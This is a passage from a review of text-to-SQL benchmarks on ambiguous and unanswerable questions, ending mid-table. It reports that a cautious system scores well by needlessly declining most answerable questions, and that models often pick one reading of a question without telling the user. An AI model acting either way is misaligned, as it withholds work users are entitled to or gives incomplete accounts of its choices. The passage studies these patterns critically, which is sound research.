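They tested AmbiSQL, a system designed to find ambiguous phrases and ask the user multiple-choice questions about them (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025). With GPT-5 as its underlying model and no examples from CLARITY, its detection accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100% across the groups, but its match accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 57.8%.

### Why a test needs clear questions too

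All the questions in CLARITY's detection test are ambiguous, so a program that printed "ambiguous" every time would score 100%. The results cover questions with one or two ambiguous terms, for both columns and values, on Spider and BIRD. The near-perfect scores measure how often systems detect ambiguity, but not how often they wrongly flag answerable questions.

AmbiSQL doesn't flag every question. When Sarwar and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, its detection rate fell to 84.6% on Spider questions with one lexical ambiguity. But that figure doesn't measure how often it would interrupt a user whose question was clear. Ding and colleagues report no false-alarm rate either, and all 40 questions in their demonstration set are ambiguous. They evidently expected some false alarms, because every clarifying question has an "Abstain" option for users who find it irrelevant.

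If most questions are clear, a detector of ambiguous questions can raise more false alarms than correct ones, even if it flags only a minority of the clear questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and the detector flags 99 of them along with 30% of the 900 clear ones. It interrupts users 369 times, and only 27% of those interruptions are useful.

A benchmark therefore needs answerable questions as controls. This is also true when it tests unanswerable questions, since a system that declines everything would score perfectly on those alone. Several benchmarks include controls. PRACTIQ uses original Spider questions, and AMBROSIA uses 2,965 clear questions that people wrote to express the different readings of its ambiguous ones. One of AMBROSIA's clear questions asks for "all horror films" and also for thrillers with a budget of 20 million. AIR produced a second reading that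 applied the budget to both genres. A test without controls would have missed this false alarm. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) likewise measures how often a system that checks finished queries flags ones known to be correct.

Control questions should differ from the problem questions only in lacking the problem. If the original Spider and BIRD questions were the controls for CLARITY, length would be a clue, because on BIRD the generated questions average 17.5 words or word-like units and the originals 14.9. A model might also learn to spot odd phrases such as "identity component" instead of checking the schema. The clear versions that GPT-5 writes before it inserts CLARITY's pivot terms would be better controls, since they differ from the final questions in little else.

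### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Controls reveal both kinds of error, but a benchmark still has to decide how much each one matters. A wrong figure that a hospital acts on is worse than a refusal to answer. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, made this explicit with a penalty c for every wrong query:

| Model's response | A correct query exists | No correct query exists |
|---|---|---|
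| Correct query | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong query | −c | −c |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 1 |

The reliability score is the average over all N questions:

score(c) = (1/N) Σ φ_c(x)

where φ_c(x) is the value from the table for question x. With c = 10, one wrong query cancels ten correct responses. Lee and colleagues also use c = 0, which ignores mistakes, and c = N, under which a single mistake makes the score negative even if everything else is right.

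The penalty determines how confident a system should be before it answers. Suppose the system knows that a correct query exists and has a probability p of writing it. Answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), and declining scores 0, so it should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 0, any guess is worthwhile. At c = 1, the system needs to be more than 50% sure of its answer, and at c = 10, more than 91%. If the question might be unanswerable, the required confidence rises a little further, because declining could then earn a point.

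Two of the systems that Lee and colleagues tested in 2024 show how the ranking can reverse. In the bold system, GPT-4o filters out questions it classifies as unanswerable, and GPT-3.5 writes SQL for the rest. The cautious system adds a second GPT-4o check, which can withhold the finished query. The test has 952 questions based on ATIS, a dataset about flights, and half of them have no correct query. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

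| System | Correct queries | Correctly declined | Wrong queries | Needlessly declined | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 376 | 470 | 87 | 19 | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| Cautious | 43 | 476 | 3 | 430 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 476 | 0 | 476 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Each unit of c costs the bold system about 9.1 points and the cautious one about 0.3. Their scores are equal when

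88.9 − 9.14c = 54.5 − 0.32c

which gives c ≈ 3.9. The bold system is better if a wrong answer cancels fewer than about four correct responses, and the cautious one is better if it cancels more.

The cautious system answers only 46 of the 476 questions that have a correct query, and most of its score comes from declining questions that have none. Lee and colleagues describe any score above zero as good enough for deployment, but a system that cannot write SQL would meet that standard on this test.

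That result depends on the test's even split. If only 10% of the questions were unanswerable and each system kept the same error rates, the cautious system's score at c = 0 would fall from 54.5 to about 18, while the bold system's would fall only to about 81. The crossing point would move only from 3.9 to 4.2. A report of a reliability score therefore needs to include the share of unanswerable questions and the score for declining every question.

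A high penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. If a program marks a correct query as wrong, the system loses one point at c = 0 but eleven at c = 10. On a test with only answerable questions, a perfect system would score 45 instead of 100 at c = 10 if the program wrongly rejected 5% of its queries.

TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions because they require a conversation, so its scoring table has no entry for asking the user to clarify. One could add a small penalty a for asking, so that a correct answer after a clarifying question scores 1 − a. Suppose 90% of people who ask about "capacity" mean seating, and a = 0.2. Asking then scores 0.8 if the system goes on to write the right query. Answering immediately with the seating query scores 0.9 − 0.1c on average, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. The system should answer immediately at c = 0 and ask at c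 = 10, and the two choices score the same at c = 1.

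## How well do models notice ambiguity and find every reading?

When a model has only one chance to respond to an ambiguous question, having it write more queries helps less than one might expect. In 2023, Bhaskar and colleagues looked at methods such as beam search, which builds several outputs at once, one word at a time, and keeps the most probable. As *Probing Ambiguity* summarises their results, the outputs were mostly small variations on the model's favourite query. For the stadium question, such a list might look like this:

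- `SELECT MAX(seating) FROM stadium`
- `SELECT MAX(s.seating) FROM stadium AS s`
- `SELECT seating FROM stadium ORDER BY seating DESC LIMIT 1`

All three return 45,000. Every query can be written in many ways, and another version of the query for the most probable reading is often more probable than any query for a different reading.

In 2024, Saparina and Lapata prompted several models to write a query for each interpretation of AMBROSIA's questions. The best, Meta's Llama 3-70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and 66% on clear ones.

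A model that never noticed any ambiguity would do about as well. Of AMBROSIA's 1,277 ambiguous questions, 866 have two readings and 411 have three. One correct query per question would give an average recall of

(866 × 1/2 + 411 × 1/3) / 1,277 ≈ 45%

Llama found the right result for only 66% of the clear questions, and 66% of 45% is about 30%. The test portion may have a slightly different mix of questions from the whole dataset, but the calculation fits Saparina and Lapata's observation that models often capture only one interpretation.

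### Training a model to find other readings

The same two researchers later built two systems that did much better. DisambigParse (2025) first lists the interpretations in words, uses a trained model to add any that are missing, and then writes SQL for each. IntentRL (2026) learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs. *Probing Ambiguity* quotes these results for AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions:

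| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model with 235 billion parameters | 46.2% | not quoted |
| DisambigParse | 59.7% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary training on example answers | 68.5% | not quoted |
| IntentRL | 82.4% | 77.5% |

The large prompted model still scores close to the 45% that a model would get by writing one correct query per question. IntentRL clearly finds more than one reading, but it was trained on AMBROSIA, where many gold queries follow fixed templates. On AmbiQT, which it was not trained on, its recall was 69.5%, and it found every gold result for only 52.5% of the questions.

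### What examples taught GPT-5

Sarwar and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on CLARITY's Spider questions with ambiguous columns, using the AMBROSIA prompt. They then added two worked examples for each kind of ambiguity. In one version, they also annotated the examples with the pivot term and the columns it could refer to. The test questions never had these annotations.

The table reports strict match, which requires a model to produce exactly the gold queries. For models other than GPT-5, the figures are averages of the lexical and semantic scores, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

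| Model | One ambiguity, no examples | Two ambiguities, no examples | One ambiguity, annotated examples | Two ambiguities, annotated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 3% | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 4% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 5% | 56% | 60% |
| Grok-3 Mini Fast | 24% | 7% | 58% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 24% | 6% | 62% | 41% |

The scores without examples are too low for ambiguity alone to explain. GPT-5's lenient match, which requires only one correct query, was 19.2% on questions with one ambiguity. When Sarwar and colleagues gave it whole conversations about such questions, its execution accuracy was 73.0% for lexical ambiguities and 77.6% for semantic ones. Clarifications in the conversations account for some of the difference, but the structural comparison probably also rejected many correct queries that GPT-5 had written in another style.

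Examples without annotations raised GPT-5's lenient match to 62.7%. Lenient match requires only one correct query per question, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to noticing ambiguity. Strict match divided by lenient match is a better measure. It gives the share of questions with a complete set of queries, among those where GPT-5 got at least one right.

| Prompt | One ambiguity | Two ambiguities |
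|---|---|---|
| No examples | 78% | 34% |
| Examples without annotations | 80% | 38% |
| Annotated examples | 91% | 86% |

By this measure, plain examples made little difference, but annotated examples more than doubled the share of complete answers to questions with two ambiguities. The annotations show how to find the vague term, list every column that fits it, and write a query for each combination.

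They also teach a model the benchmark's own conventions, such as writing one query per matching column and leaving out readings like total capacity. Real users don't follow these conventions, so the improvement may be smaller on their questions. The group with two ambiguities is also small, and the confidence interval for GPT-5's 60.1% runs from 51.6% to 71.0%.

Sarwar and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply when a question has several ambiguities. It does fall sharply when models are given no examples, but the larger number of readings is enough to explain this. When given annotated examples, GPT-5 did slightly better on questions with two ambiguities than on questions with one.

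GPT-5 also showed no visible advantage from having written the questions. When given no examples, it scored lower than three of the other four models on questions with one ambiguity.

### Finding the wrong ambiguity

AmbiSQL flagged nearly every ambiguous question in CLARITY but often asked the user about the wrong thing. The table shows how often its clarifying questions and suggested columns matched the recorded ambiguity.

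| Questions with ambiguous columns | Flagged | Matched | Matched, with CLARITY examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, one ambiguity | 99.6% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| Spider, two ambiguities | 100% | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| BIRD, one ambiguity | 98.9% | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| BIRD, two ambiguities | 100% | 5.4% | 7.0% |

In this test, two ambiguities seem harder than one. If AmbiSQL had an independent 57.8% chance of finding each ambiguity, it would find both in about 33% of the Spider questions. It found both in only 20.4%, perhaps because it sometimes stopped after finding one. The gap is wider on BIRD, where the same calculation gives 25%, although that group has only a few dozen questions.

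Ambiguous values were harder still. For questions with one such value, the match rate was 22.0% on Spider and 37.7% on BIRD.

Sarwar and colleagues attribute many of the errors to AmbiSQL picking the wrong term. But some of those terms may be real ambiguities that CLARITY did not record, because the original Spider and BIRD questions were not always clear. Asking about those ambiguities would be useful to a user.

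### Making a model argue for another reading

*Probing Ambiguity* describes a way to find more readings without any training. Its system, AIR, divides the work between several prompts:

1. One prompt, called the Anchor, produces the most likely reading and a confidence from 0 to 1 that no other reading is reasonable. If the confidence is at least 0.95, the search ends.
2. A second prompt, the Adversary, receives that reading and has to find a different one that the question supports. The system discards a proposal with a confidence below 0.5. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new or has five readings.
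3. A third prompt writes SQL for each reading. A program runs the queries and drops any reading that returns the same result as another.
4. If several readings remain, a final prompt explains to the user how their results differ.

The second step addresses the problem Bhaskar and colleagues found with beam search. A model asked only for variety can reword its default reading, but the Adversary is given a reading and must produce a different one.

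The paper compares AIR, a simple prompt for several queries and IntentRL on 440 AMBROSIA questions, 131 of them ambiguous. AIR and the simple prompt both use Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. These are recall figures for ambiguous and clear questions together:

| Method | With all the rows | With only the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 69.7% | 61.0% |
| AIR | 81.8% | 75.7% |
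| IntentRL | 85.4% | 69.1% |

Because 70% of the questions are clear, these averages understate AIR's effect on the ambiguous ones. Recall was 72.2% when the system rejected all of the Adversary's proposals and 82.7% when it accepted all of them. If the proposals helped only on ambiguous questions, that 10.5-point difference would mean a gain of about 35 points on those questions (10.5 × 440 / 131). The true gain is probably smaller, since an alternative can also supply the correct reading of a clear question that the Anchor misread. Accepting every proposal also reduced precision from 86.2% to 70.5%.

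The paper suggests that IntentRL lost more than AIR without the rows because it had learned data-dependent shortcuts in training. IntentRL's results on AmbiQT support this, since its recall there fell by only about one point without the rows. AIR found every gold result for 43.9% of the AmbiQT questions, fewer than IntentRL, but had higher precision (75.8% versus 59.0%). AIR is also slow, at about 40 seconds per question, and the Adversary takes more than half of that time.

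### Which ambiguities do models miss?

In the ABISS recognition test, a model has to classify a question as one of 13 types. It receives the question, the schema with sample data, any evidence, and definitions and examples of the types. Sullutrone and colleagues ran the test on nine open models, with 7 to 125 billion parameters, and on Claude Haiku 5.5.

The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. The four largest open models identified 58% of the ambiguous questions on the BIRD databases and 59% on the Spider ones, while the five smaller models identified 36% and 42% respectively. All ten did far better on the other types, identifying 98% to 99% of answerable questions and 85% to 89% of unanswerable ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored highest overall, with 79.0% on BIRD and 83.3% on Spider.

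When a model recognized that a question was ambiguous, it chose the correct one of the seven types of ambiguous question 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice. The definitions were therefore clear enough, and the difficulty was in detecting ambiguity at all.

Models usually recognised vague words, missing facts about the user and conflicting notes. But they recognised scope and attachment ambiguities in at most a quarter of cases, and they often missed words that fit several columns or several entities. Average recognition rates for these four harder types ranged from 13% to 38%.

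The easier types are probably easier to notice because they contain a visible sign of the problem. The words "recent" and "my" appear in the question, and conflicting notes appear side by side in the prompt. The ambiguity in "the students' emails" is apparent only to someone who notices that the schema has two email columns. "Professors and students in engineering" looks like ordinary English, and most readers would also miss its second meaning.

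Some of the misses may be reasonable, since human auditors found both readings natural in only 84.3% of cases. But even if models had called every question with an unnatural reading answerable, that would explain at most about a third of the misses.

AmbiSQL's near-perfect detection is consistent with these results. AmbiSQL is designed to find ambiguities and was tested only on ambiguous questions, whereas the models in ABISS could label a question "answerable" and did so too often.

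### Able to compute a reading, but silent about it

A model can miss a reading because it cannot write the query for it, or because it can write the query but does not mention the reading. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) separates these two causes for choices about calculation, which other ambiguity benchmarks mostly leave out.

One of their examples asks for the average rental price per day of films in each rating category. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But the average price of $6 divided by the average duration of four days is $1.50. Both calculations fit the question and are simple to write in SQL.

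For each choice of this kind, Xu and colleagues wrote three versions of the same request. One specified the first calculation, one specified the second, and one left the choice open. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one reading of the open request, it was able to find the other reading.

The requests come from SpecBridge, the team's generator, which creates new queries on unmodified databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a newer benchmark. The choices come from BIRD and Spider questions that models had failed because of the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the requests, and programs and two models checked them. Two of the authors then reviewed 307 sets of three requests and kept 232. The final test has 204 sets, covering only the kinds of choice on which the gold queries of BIRD and Spider differ.

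The prompt included instructions to mention any important assumption and to provide SQL for any other reading the request supports, but the models often gave SQL for only one reading. The table covers the sets where the model answered both specific requests correctly.

| Model | Gave both readings of the open request |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
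| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly, so they differed much more in what they reported than in what they could compute. When a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading on request in 72% to 94% of cases. It mentioned that more than one reading was possible in only 38% to 70% of the sets.

Some responses noted that a question had more than one reading but left the user to work out the alternative. For the film question, all four models averaged the daily prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both noted that another calculation was possible, but only Sonnet gave it.

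At most one of each model's 204 responses described a choice as open when the request had settled it, so the models were not simply cautious about everything. The pattern was similar in ABISS, where models rarely flagged clear questions but often accepted ambiguous ones.

Here too, the models noticed ambiguity more often when the wording contained a visible clue. Most of the requests about cut-offs gave a value "as the cutoff" without specifying whether it was included, and the models gave both readings in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute both. Ties were much harder to notice, and no model gave both readings for more than one set about them. A request for the top ten does not specify what to do if the tenth and eleventh are equal.

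Sampling several queries did not reliably produce both readings, and neither had beam search in 2023. For 55 of the sets, Xu and colleagues drew five queries per set from each model, without asking for explanations. No model produced both readings in more than 14 sets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 covered both in 34 when it gave a single response with an explanation.

Without the authors' review, which kept only sets in which they found both readings reasonable, the models did worse, giving both readings in only 11% to 48% of the sets they could compute. The selection of questions therefore does not appear to have exaggerated the gap. The figure also does not depend on a complete list of readings, because an extra reading of an open request never counted against a model.

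### Newer models on AMBROSIA

Xu and colleagues also tested recent models on AMBROSIA. The table compares three methods on 90 ambiguous and 60 clear questions. "Ask for all readings" is the original AMBROSIA prompt, and DisambigParse is a prompt-only version of that method. Decide-Then-Answer, the team's own method, first lists a question's readings if there are several, then answers each in a separate call.

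| Model | Method | Found every reading | Correct queries on clear questions | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ask for all readings | 29% | 49.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DisambigParse | 33% | 47.1% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Decide-Then-Answer | 36% | 62.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Ask for all readings | 20% | 61.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | DisambigParse | 60% | 43.7% | 6.7 |
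| GPT-6 Sol | Decide-Then-Answer | 41% | 66.7% | 2.6 |

DisambigParse helped GPT-6 Sol find far more readings, but it also added more wrong queries for clear questions because it has no step for recognising them. Decide-Then-Answer avoids most of these extra wrong queries. On the team's own requests, its first step correctly found nothing to clarify in 86% to 90% of the specific ones.

The scores on clear questions suggest that AMBROSIA's gold results leave out some reasonable answers, like AIR's query for venues that hold at least 500 people. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gave only one query, each was right 65.0% of the time, about the same as Llama 3-70B in 2024, although models have very likely improved at simple SQL since then. IntentRL, which was trained on AMBROSIA's own answers, did better. Its published scores imply a recall of about 87% on clear questions, although it had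 five attempts at each.

Strict gold results cannot explain all the missing readings. Xu and colleagues found that even when the four models they tested had answered every clear version of a question correctly, they gave all the readings of the ambiguous version in only 12% to 28% of cases.

### A default that models share

When models give only one reading of an ambiguous question, they tend to choose the same one. Sullutrone and colleagues looked at answers that models gave without asking for clarification. They counted a model as leaning towards one of a question's two readings if at least three of its answers matched one reading or the other and most of those matched the same one. For 259 ambiguous questions, at least five models had a leaning, and on average 94.0% of those models leaned the same way.

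Some agreement would occur by chance. If five models each picked one of two answers at random, an average of 3.4 of them, or 69%, would pick the majority answer. The figure is lower for larger groups, and it is 64.0% for the mix of group sizes in this test. The observed agreement is far above that.

When models were free to ask the user, they also asked less often if the question had a strong default reading. They skipped the clarifying question in 51% of conversations if at least 90% of the forced answers to that question took the same reading, compared with 22% for other questions.

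Xu and colleagues also found that models tended to favor the same reading in the requests written for their study. For ties and counts, one reading follows the usual convention in BIRD and Spider, which is to return a single row for an extreme value and to count rows instead of distinct things. When a model's main answer took one of the two readings, it followed the convention in 76% to 91% of cases. Models may have learned this habit from existing queries, or they may favor the conventional reading because its SQL is simpler. The data cannot separate these explanations.

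The preference reversed on BIRD's own questions about ties and counts, where 90 answers took the other reading and 37 matched the gold query. A user who has learned which reading a model usually takes could therefore still be wrong about how it will interpret the next question.

### Is the default a mistake?

A default is often a good guess, as with the total population of a parish. One of AIR's recorded failures on AMBROSIA is similar. The question was "What experience do I need for the open position with the greatest salary?", and the table had columns for minimum and preferred years of experience. AIR gave the minimum, but the benchmark also required the preferred years and a combination of the two. Since the user asked what they "need", the minimum seems the best answer.

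A model's default reading can even be better than the gold query's. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The gold query counts rows and returns 2,260, but these rows cover only 55 distinct accounts, and most people who ask "how many accounts" would want 55. Xu and colleagues selected 79 BIRD questions for which two of the authors accepted a second reading. The four models scored 25% on these questions when judged against BIRD's gold queries alone and 57% when either reading counted as correct.

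But agreement among models doesn't show that users would agree with them. The 94.0% in ABISS is a share of models, which have similar training data and make similar mistakes. The scores in ABISS don't show what users would choose either, because they treat both readings as equally common. To find out whether the shared default is sensible, researchers would have to ask people what they meant by the same questions.

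Even a good default fails some users, and in calculations the consequences can be serious. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country, then across countries, and reported that economies with high debt shrank by 0.1% a year. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, they grew by 2.2%. The weighting was only part of the difference, but readers could not have guessed from the result that it mattered.

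The stronger criticism is therefore that models choose an interpretation without telling the user. A model could answer "45,000, counting seats only", and a user who wanted standing room counted could correct it. Such notes would be reliable, because when the models in Xu and colleagues' test stated their interpretation, it matched their SQL in 99% to 100% of responses. Yet that answer gets the same score as a bare 45,000 under recall and strict match, which don't measure explanations.

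## How are unanswerable questions made, and do models decline them?

A model that overlooks an ambiguity still has a fair chance of writing one of the right queries. If the question is unanswerable, any query is wrong, and the model should instead explain what is missing. To test this, benchmark builders need questions that sound ordinary but have no answer in the database. They either remove something the question needs from the database or ask for something the database never contained.

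### Taking away what the question needs

PRACTIQ has 1,101 unanswerable questions of four kinds. Dong and colleagues give these examples:

| What the database lacks | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The column with the answer | 482 | "What is the airport name for airport 'AKO'?", with no column for airport names |
| A column for the filter | 236 | "What is the total surface area of the continents Asia and Europe?", with no column for continents |
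| A link between tables | 213 | "What is the name of the singer whose album is 'Thriller'?", with no declared link between albums and singers |
| A value | 170 | A count of the car models made by the American Motor Company, with no such maker in the database |

To make questions unanswerable, the team changed Spider's databases, as it did for most of the ambiguous ones. For example, to create a question about a missing value, a program removes that value from the database and leaves the question as a person wrote it.

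Lin and colleagues made 200 of the flawed questions in PremiseSQL in a similar way. They left the question unchanged and withheld 30% of the parts of the schema that the gold query needs. For example, "List the powers of Hunter Zolomon" is paired with a schema that has no way to connect a character to a superpower.

This method can fail because the remaining data may be enough to answer the question. The table in the continents example still has each country's name, region and surface area. A model that knows which countries are in Asia and Europe could list them in a filter and add up their areas.

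### Asking for something that was never there

SQUAB leaves the table unchanged and invents a column. For a table of customers with an identification number, name, age and region, GPT-4o proposes a plausible addition, `customer_segment`, and states whether it would hold categories or numbers. A program puts the new name into a template that suits its type, so that no query averages a category:

`SELECT Region, COUNT("customer_segment") FROM Customers GROUP BY Region`

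GPT-4o then turns the query into the question "How many customer segments exist per region?" CLARITY also has questions about missing columns, including some with two separate gaps.

Papicchio and colleagues use the same method for calculations that nobody has defined. GPT-4o generates a function of the existing columns and Python code for it, and a template applies the function in a query. One example is a request for the "efficiency score" of the basketball player LeBron James, when the database does not define such a score. For questions beyond the scope of SQL, GPT-4o generates a function that predicts something, such as the final score of an upcoming game.

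Most of PremiseSQL's flawed questions are rewritten versions of clear ones. For example, "How many tweets have been posted on Wednesday?" becomes a request for the number likely to be posted next Wednesday. Other questions ask for an actor's email address when the database has none, a patient's "serious" allergies when it does not record severity, or films with an Oscar nomination when it has no data on awards. One of the contradictory questions asks for an episode that both won and lost the same award.

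Lin and colleagues discarded most of these rewrites. GPT-5.1 produced 15,192 candidates, including ambiguous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked them, with instructions to reject by default and to look for problems before reaching a verdict. It passed 42%, and human reviewers accepted 35% of those, which left 2,248 questions for 1,600 places. The 200 questions with a reduced schema did not go through this process.

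AMBROSIA has no unanswerable questions, but a later dataset, Ambrosia+, has 2,535. EHRSQL, a 2022 dataset for electronic health records, began with a poll of 222 hospital staff about what they would like to ask. Its creators tried to match the questions to two public hospital databases and kept some that the databases could not answer. EHRSQL's unanswerable questions therefore reflect what staff wanted to know, while those in the synthetic datasets reflect what a program removed or a model invented.

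### How can anyone know that no query works?

A question is unanswerable under the definition f(q, D, K) if no query correctly answers it. To prove that, a benchmark builder would have to rule out every possible query. A program can test whether a query runs, but not whether it "correctly answers" a question written in ordinary language.

SQUAB tests only the query it generated, and discards the question if that query runs on the database. This catches a proposed column that already exists under the same name, but it would miss an existing column called `client_type` that stores customer segments, because a query for `customer_segment` would still fail.

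The check also covers only one table. GPT-4o sees that table's columns when it proposes a new column, and the query reads only from that table. In a company database with 99 tables, such as Beaver, the customer segments could easily be in another table. The "unanswerable" label would then be correct for a model that sees only the customer table, but not for a system with access to the whole database.

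A query can also run when it should fail. SQLite, a database program that many text-to-SQL benchmarks use, normally treats an unknown name in double quotes as text, so it would run the query above and return the number of customers in each region. A check that required the query to fail would then discard a valid unanswerable question.

Papicchio and colleagues concede that no program confirms that questions that call for predictions are beyond SQL. They asked an expert at a company to rate how well unanswerable questions generated from the company's tables matched their category, with 24 questions of each type. The expert gave high ratings to all the questions about missing columns and predictions, but the lowest rating to 9 of the 24 about undefined calculations.

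A published example suggests how such questions go wrong. The table has columns for age, income and credit score, and the question is "Calculate the average interest rate." Most people would expect an interest rate to be stored data, so this looks like a missing column. The Python code for the function also uses an account balance and a loan history, neither of which is in the table.

ABISS has a stronger test because it looks for queries that the question's writer missed. The two council models that did not write the question try to answer it in SQL. An attempt must run within three seconds, read at least one table and return at least one real value. An attempt that passes goes to the judges as an ordinary candidate answer, without the explanation of why the question should be unanswerable. The judges must reject any query that assumes a threshold or definition, or only approximates the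 request.

This test removed 253 of the 2,698 questions that reached it. It drops a question only if both judges whose votes count accept a query for it, so it still favours keeping questions. Sullutrone and colleagues therefore describe the remaining questions as unsolved under their procedure, not as proven unanswerable. A stronger model might find a query that the council missed, which would make the label wrong.

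The human audit suggests that few such errors remain. Two experts agreed that 39 of 40 sampled questions were truly unanswerable. However, they could see the explanation of what was missing, which may have made them less likely to look for another way to answer.

### Questions that a good analyst might answer

Some labels depend on a benchmark's convention for missing values. PRACTIQ requires the assistant to point out that a requested value is absent, as with the question about the American Motor Company, whereas PremiseSQL expects a query anyway. One of PremiseSQL's valid control questions is "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?", although the rows shown to the models did not include Roma. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro noted that the query would return nothing but wrote it anyway, and got credit. Claude Opus 5.5 lost credit because it wrote no SQL, on the grounds that Roma did not appear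 in the city table, a response PRACTIQ would probably have rewarded.

Lin and colleagues have a good reason for their rule, since a few sample rows do not show that a value is absent from the whole table. But when the value is absent, the query's result can mislead. A query for a year returns an empty table, which at least looks unusual, but a count of the American Motor Company's models returns 0, which looks like a fact about the company. The most useful response would be the query with a note that the company is not in the data, but neither benchmark has a separate score for that.

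The "Thriller" question is also doubtful because it may be answerable. The albums table has a `singerId` column, and the singers table has a `Singer_ID` column. The schema declares no link between them, but many analysts would try to join the tables on these columns. The query would return the right singer if both tables use the same singer IDs, and the wrong one if they don't.

Whether a question with an undefined calculation is answerable depends on how much general knowledge a system may use. The National Basketball Association's formula for a player's efficiency adds points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks, subtracts missed shots and turnovers, and divides by games played. The table in the LeBron James example has only shooting percentages, so the formula can't be used there. If a table had all those statistics, an analyst could reasonably apply the formula and say so. SQUAB could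 still label the question unanswerable, because the database does not define the function.

Forecasts are not always beyond SQL either. Suppose a table records the number of tweets y on each day x for n days. The slope of the straight line that best fits the data is

b = (n Σxy − Σx Σy) / (n Σx² − (Σx)²)

SQL can calculate each of these sums, and therefore a simple forecast. But there is no agreed forecasting method, and a seasonal model would give a different number, so the request is closer to one with an undefined term than to one that SQL cannot express. The question about next Wednesday is a clearer case, because its table stores only the names of weekdays, without dates.

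### What models did in 2024

Systems that were not instructed to decline rarely did. Dong and colleagues gave some of PRACTIQ's questions to DIN-SQL, a prompting method whose worked examples were all answerable. When the column with the answer was missing, 45% of its queries used the deleted column anyway, and the other 55% were wrong in some other way. When a link between tables was missing, 56% of its queries contained syntax errors or invented columns. Queries with invented columns usually fail with an error the user can see, whereas a query that uses the wrong existing column returns a result that looks normal.

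SQUAB's test prompt instructs models to return "NOT ANSWERABLE" when appropriate. Papicchio and colleagues compared SQUAB's questions with ones that GPT-4o wrote directly, without the pipeline. The table shows how often models declined. In each cell, the first figure is for SQUAB's questions and the second is for the directly written ones.

| Tables and type of question | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
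|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA, missing column | 66% / 92% | 55% / 90% | 29% / 76% |
| AMBROSIA, undefined calculation | 43% / 100% | 29% / 99% | 7% / 31% |
| AMBROSIA, beyond SQL | 91% / 99% | 90% / 99% | 35% / 38% |
| Beaver, missing column | 41% / 87% | 28% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Beaver, undefined calculation | 45% / 99% | 24% / 94% | 0% / 0% |
| Beaver, beyond SQL | 78% / 99% | 71% / 97% | 0% / 2% |

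A fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never declined. On AMBROSIA's tables, the four models declined an average of 37% of SQUAB's questions and 61% of the directly written ones. On Beaver's tables, the averages were 24% and 46%. The two Llama models lower these averages considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini alone averaged 62% and 97% on AMBROSIA's tables, and 48% and 92% on Beaver's.

Papicchio and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that SQUAB's questions are harder, which is plausible for missing columns. But the largest gaps are for undefined calculations, where the expert trusted the labels least. A model that answers a question wrongly labelled unanswerable is counted as failing, so labelling errors could also lower the scores. The test also has no answerable questions as controls.

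PRACTIQ does include answerable questions. Given three examples per category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right one of PRACTIQ's nine labels 74.3% of the time, compared with about 88% for human experts. Supplying the relevant database values raised the model's score to 77.4%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved 64.7% execution accuracy on PRACTIQ's finished conversations about missing answer columns, but this score does not measure whether the model declines unanswerable questions. By the time it had to write SQL, the assistant in the conversation had already explained the problem and the user had asked for something else, such as the airport's country instead of its name.

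Sarwar and colleagues also gave models whole conversations from CLARITY. On missing columns, four of the five models scored 83% or more, while LLaMA-3.3 scored 44% on questions with a single gap. If an earlier turn already reveals that the column does not exist, a model can score well by following the conversation, even if it would not have noticed the gap in the opening question.

### Can models explain what is missing?

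ABISS requires a model to explain why a question has no answer, not just decline it. Three models judge the explanation against the recorded reason and reject it if it is false or too vague to be useful. Calling an answerable or ambiguous question unanswerable also counts as a failure, so a model cannot score well by always declining.

When models classified each question and then responded with access to their own label, their feedback accuracy averaged 82.4% on the BIRD databases and 84.1% on the Spider databases. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.7% and 90.6%, slightly behind GPT-OSS at 89.7% and 92.5%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 66.9% and 70.6%. These figures may be a little high because the judges accepted some explanations that human annotators rejected.

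Models are much worse at declining questions when some kinds of information are missing than others. The table shows feedback accuracy for questions that depend on an outside fact or policy, such as the rule for awarding a "gold badge".

| Information in the prompt | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
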